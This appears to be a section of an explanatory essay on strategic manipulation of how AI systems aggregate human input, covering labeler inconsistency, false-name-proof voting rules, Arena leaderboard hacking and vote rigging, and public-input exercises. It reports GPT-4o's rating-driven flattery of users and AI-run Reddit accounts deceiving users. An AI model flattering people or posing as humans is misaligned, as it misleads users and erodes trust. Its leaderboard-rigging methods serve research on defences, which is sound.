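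These errors did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the labelers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing these labelers produces better AI systems. Inattention may explain some of the inconsistency, though people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. The second dataset's figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, so it may not apply to labeling in general.

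What people know about a system also affects their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that showing labelers a single video of a system's behaviour significantly changed their stated preferences. A strategyproof method does not solve this problem, because it only gives people a reason to report the preferences they have.

Companies also train systems on written principles, which reduces the role of labelers' votes. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against a list of principles. Ghafouri and colleagues say human feedback may become less important as developers rely more on answers that a computer can check, but they note that it remains central to safety training. Halpern and colleagues add that somebody still has to choose the principles and decide what to do when they conflict. If a company does this alone, there is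 no vote to manipulate, but if it asks the public to choose among several lists, voters may again have a reason to misreport their preferences.

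## Open platforms, false accounts and public input to AI

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes a fixed list of voters who each cast one ballot on a fixed list of options. A company that hires labelers can roughly meet these conditions because it knows whom it pays. The conditions do not hold when an AI system learns from anyone who clicks, rates or comments. One person may send thousands of inputs under many names, and on some platforms participants also choose the questions and add new options. Once people learn how a platform uses their input, they can change what they submit.

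### One person with many accounts

False-name manipulation means casting extra ballots under additional identities to get a better result. It can work even under rules where nobody can gain by lying. Suppose three people want a, two want b, and the majority decides. If one of b's supporters opens two more accounts, b wins by 4 votes to 3. Under random ballot, five more accounts would raise b's chance from 2/5 to 7/10. In the committee that used the median of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, the member who wants 90 could raise the result from 30 to 60 by submitting three reports instead of one.

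A rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting additional ballots, whether or not they match the first. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007; final version 2008) identifies every rule that has this property, never rewards a voter for staying away, and treats all voters alike and all options alike. Even with chance allowed, these rules all take the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the ballots and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every ballot prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

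Suppose a rule for choosing between options a and b never rewards people for voting under extra names or staying away, and a already has at least one supporter. Another ballot for a cannot raise a's chance of winning, because the existing supporter could then gain by casting it under a second name. It cannot lower a's chance either, because a new supporter would then do better to stay away. So a has the same chance with one supporter as with a hundred, and the same holds for b. A vote of 100 to 1 must therefore give the same result as a vote of 1 to 1, which is a coin toss if the rule treats both options alike.

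In the five-voter example, where three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, the most responsive rule of this kind elects a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. The probabilities would be the same if a million voters ranked a, b, c and one ranked b, c, a.

When options lie on a line, a group can do somewhat better with one of Moulin's rules. Applied to a budget, the rule picks 50 unless every member's peak, or preferred amount, lies on the same side of 50, in which case it picks the peak nearest 50. Submitting extra reports can only widen the range of peaks, which never moves the result closer to what the sender wants. But a single member who wants 50 or less can block any increase above 50.

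Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra accounts cost nothing. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies votes between two options in which each extra ballot costs a voter a fraction c of what winning is worth to them. Unless the vote is unanimous, the paper's best rule gives the leading option a probability of winning of 1/2 plus c for each vote of its lead, up to 1. An extra ballot then adds at most c to the chance of winning, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.01, a lead of 50 votes guarantees a win. As the electorate grows, the lead almost always exceeds this, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

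The protection fails if supporters split the cost of an extra ballot, because a thousand people who all benefit from it can each pay a thousandth. A rule that withstands such groups has to respond very weakly to votes. With c at 0.1, the best such rule elects an option that leads by 600,000 votes to 400,000 only 54% of the time.

### Leaderboards that rank AI models

Visitors to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for the better one. Arena combines the votes using the formula that developers use to fit reward models, so its ranking behaves much like the Borda count. The company invites people in its *FAQ* to cast as many votes as they like.

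The ranking influences customers and investors, and people bet on it. Struct, a site that lists betting markets, showed $1.81 million in trades on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026. Some markets of this type use Arena's scores to settle bets.

Under the Borda count, a model's position depends on which other models take part. Suppose the five voters above compare AI models, and the maker of a enters a second model, a′, which every voter ranks directly below a. The table shows the share of comparisons each model wins.

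| | a | a′ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a′ | 60% | – | 70% | 20% |
| With a′ | 73% | 40% | 60% | 27% |

One model can overtake another even though no voter has changed their mind. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. Adding ten copies of another model moved one model from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places. Strategic votes amounting to about 10% of the total raised some models by up to 20 places. Adding questions that suited a particular model raised it by up to 15 places, and combining such questions with copies raised one model by 45.

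Moving up two or three places took fewer than 2% of the votes. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard, and Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million, so the same gains there would take around 50 times as many.

Earlier simulations also found that a small number of votes can change the rankings near the top. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), about 700 votes moved the second-placed model to first, but the simulated attacker needed about 45,000 comparisons to cast them because the model seldom appeared. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reduces this obstacle by also using votes on other models. In its tests on 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's ranking.

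There is much less evidence that voters have manipulated the real ranking. Arena's developers said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts. One person has publicly claimed to have won bets by rigging votes, but Arena maintained that its defences stop such attacks.

Companies' own behaviour is better documented, and it broke no rule. In 2025 *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. A company that publishes only the best of many variants benefits from luck as well as quality. LMArena disputed the size of this benefit in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes arrived. The critics had simulated gains above 100 points. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven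 LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several variants, but a score stays preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

A company can also gain by chance from entering the same model twice. If two companies enter equally good models, each has an even chance of ranking first, but if one also enters an identical copy, its chance rises to about 2/3. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that such copies can benefit a company even when all voters have the same preferences. They proposed having each company rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. For example, if a company ranks copy 1 above copy 2 and they score 1,490 and 1,510, both get 1,490, so the second copy brings no benefit. Hays and colleagues proved that the remaining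 gain from entering copies is at most on the order of 1/√s, where s is the number of votes on each pair of models.

### Ratings and clicks that train a system

Ratings can skew an AI system's behavior even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

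*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users of the chat models it studied often gave no rating after a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when models tend to thank or flatter them. A system trained directly on such ratings would learn to flatter, and to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave more favourable ratings than average to conversations that could weaken their control over their own beliefs or decisions. These ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

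Other users adjust their behaviour on purpose. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. The player chose everyone's songs at random, but the researchers told participants different things about how it learned their tastes. Those told it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly used listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who did not.

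Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked so that they would not get too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

This differs from manipulating an election, because the user wants the system to learn the right thing and has no opponent. A recommender that perfectly served one person would be a harmless dictatorship, and that person would do best by behaving honestly. Users have a reason to act strategically when they think the system will give a click too much weight. But platforms learn from many users, so a click that steers one person's recommendations can distort what the system learns about others. Cen and colleagues point out that data from strategic users also poorly predict how people will behave after the platform changes its algorithm.

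### Imitating public opinion

People used false names to manipulate public consultations before chatbots existed. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation in 2017, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student had sent more than 7 million on the other side.

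Language models make comments from false accounts harder to recognise because each can be worded differently. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had used AI-run accounts there for several months without telling the other users. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented personal histories.

A person can also influence AI systems without pretending to be many people. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited one man's AI-built website about the US midterm elections in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. These figures do not measure how much the site changed the answers. But a chatbot that draws on web pages gives most weight to the people whose pages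 it finds, who may not resemble the electorate.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

Some AI companies have instead selected the people they consult. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. A survey company recruited people to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and the organisers screened for some familiarity with AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool that lets people propose statements and vote on one another's.

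Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns. The organisers favoured statements with support in every group. They scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed and multiplying the shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 40% in another scores 0.36, less than the 0.42 for a statement with 65% support in both. Anthropic's staff then removed duplicates, rewrote the chosen statements as principles and trained a model on them.

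This method protects minorities, but it also gives them a reason to vote strategically. If the second group votes against a statement it mildly likes, that statement's score falls towards zero, and one the group likes better can replace it. Participants' votes also determine which group they belong to. Since the method has many possible outcomes and no dictator, Gibbard's theorem about game forms implies that a participant's best votes sometimes depend on how others vote.

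In 2023 OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

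Neither company appears to have tested whether participants misstated their views. Participants had little reason to do so, because each was one of about 1,000 and probably did not know how the organisers would combine the answers. That might change if people came to see such exercises as binding. Company discretion can also encourage exaggeration, because someone who expects staff to compromise with them has the same reason to overstate their wishes as a member of a committee that averages its members' answers.

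### What the defences give up

Identity checks address false names directly by restoring the rule of one person, one ballot. They also remove participants' anonymity and exclude people who lack documents or do not want their political opinions linked to their name. Milder measures, such as requiring a login or a test that separates people from bots, make each account harder to create, as in Wagman and Conitzer's model, and so help less against groups.

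An organiser can confirm a result without checking every voter. If a beats b by 60 votes to 40, the organiser only needs to confirm that 41 of a's votes came from different people, because a would then win even if all of b's votes were genuine. In a close vote, however, the organiser has to check nearly all of the winning side's votes.

Random selection needs no public registration, so nobody can join by opening an account. But it shuts out people who care strongly or know a lot about the subject, and those who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. Each participant also has more influence than in a large open vote. By the square-root rule for coalitions, a few dozen people acting together could often swing a close decision in a panel of 1,000.

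Limiting each person's influence stops a few enthusiasts from dominating, but it also discards information from people who have compared many answers carefully. Without identity checks, it can give people more reason to create false accounts. For example, if a platform counts only the square root of the number of votes each account casts, a hundred votes from one account count as 10, but a hundred accounts casting one vote each count as 100.

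A platform can also limit how much other options matter. Fleisig and colleagues cite the Pacific states of Kiribati and Nauru. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, while Nauru gives an option one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third for a third, and so on. Political scientists have found that strategic votes and extra candidates are much less effective in Nauru. With a similar weighting of Arena's votes, the largest gain from entering copies fell from 15 places to 8, though the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

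Keeping the rule secret makes strategic input harder to plan but does not remove the opportunity, because Gibbard's theorem holds whether or not voters understand the procedure. People act on guesses about secret rules, as many of Cen and colleagues' participants did with platforms that keep their algorithms private. Secrecy would also give an advantage to employees and others with inside knowledge.

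Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data. Outsiders can use these to check its results, but would-be manipulators can also use them to test their plans. Arena hides the models' names until people have voted. In 2025, however, simple detectors could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. If a company kept its whole method secret, manipulation would be harder to plan, but the public could no longer tell whether the company had followed the votes.
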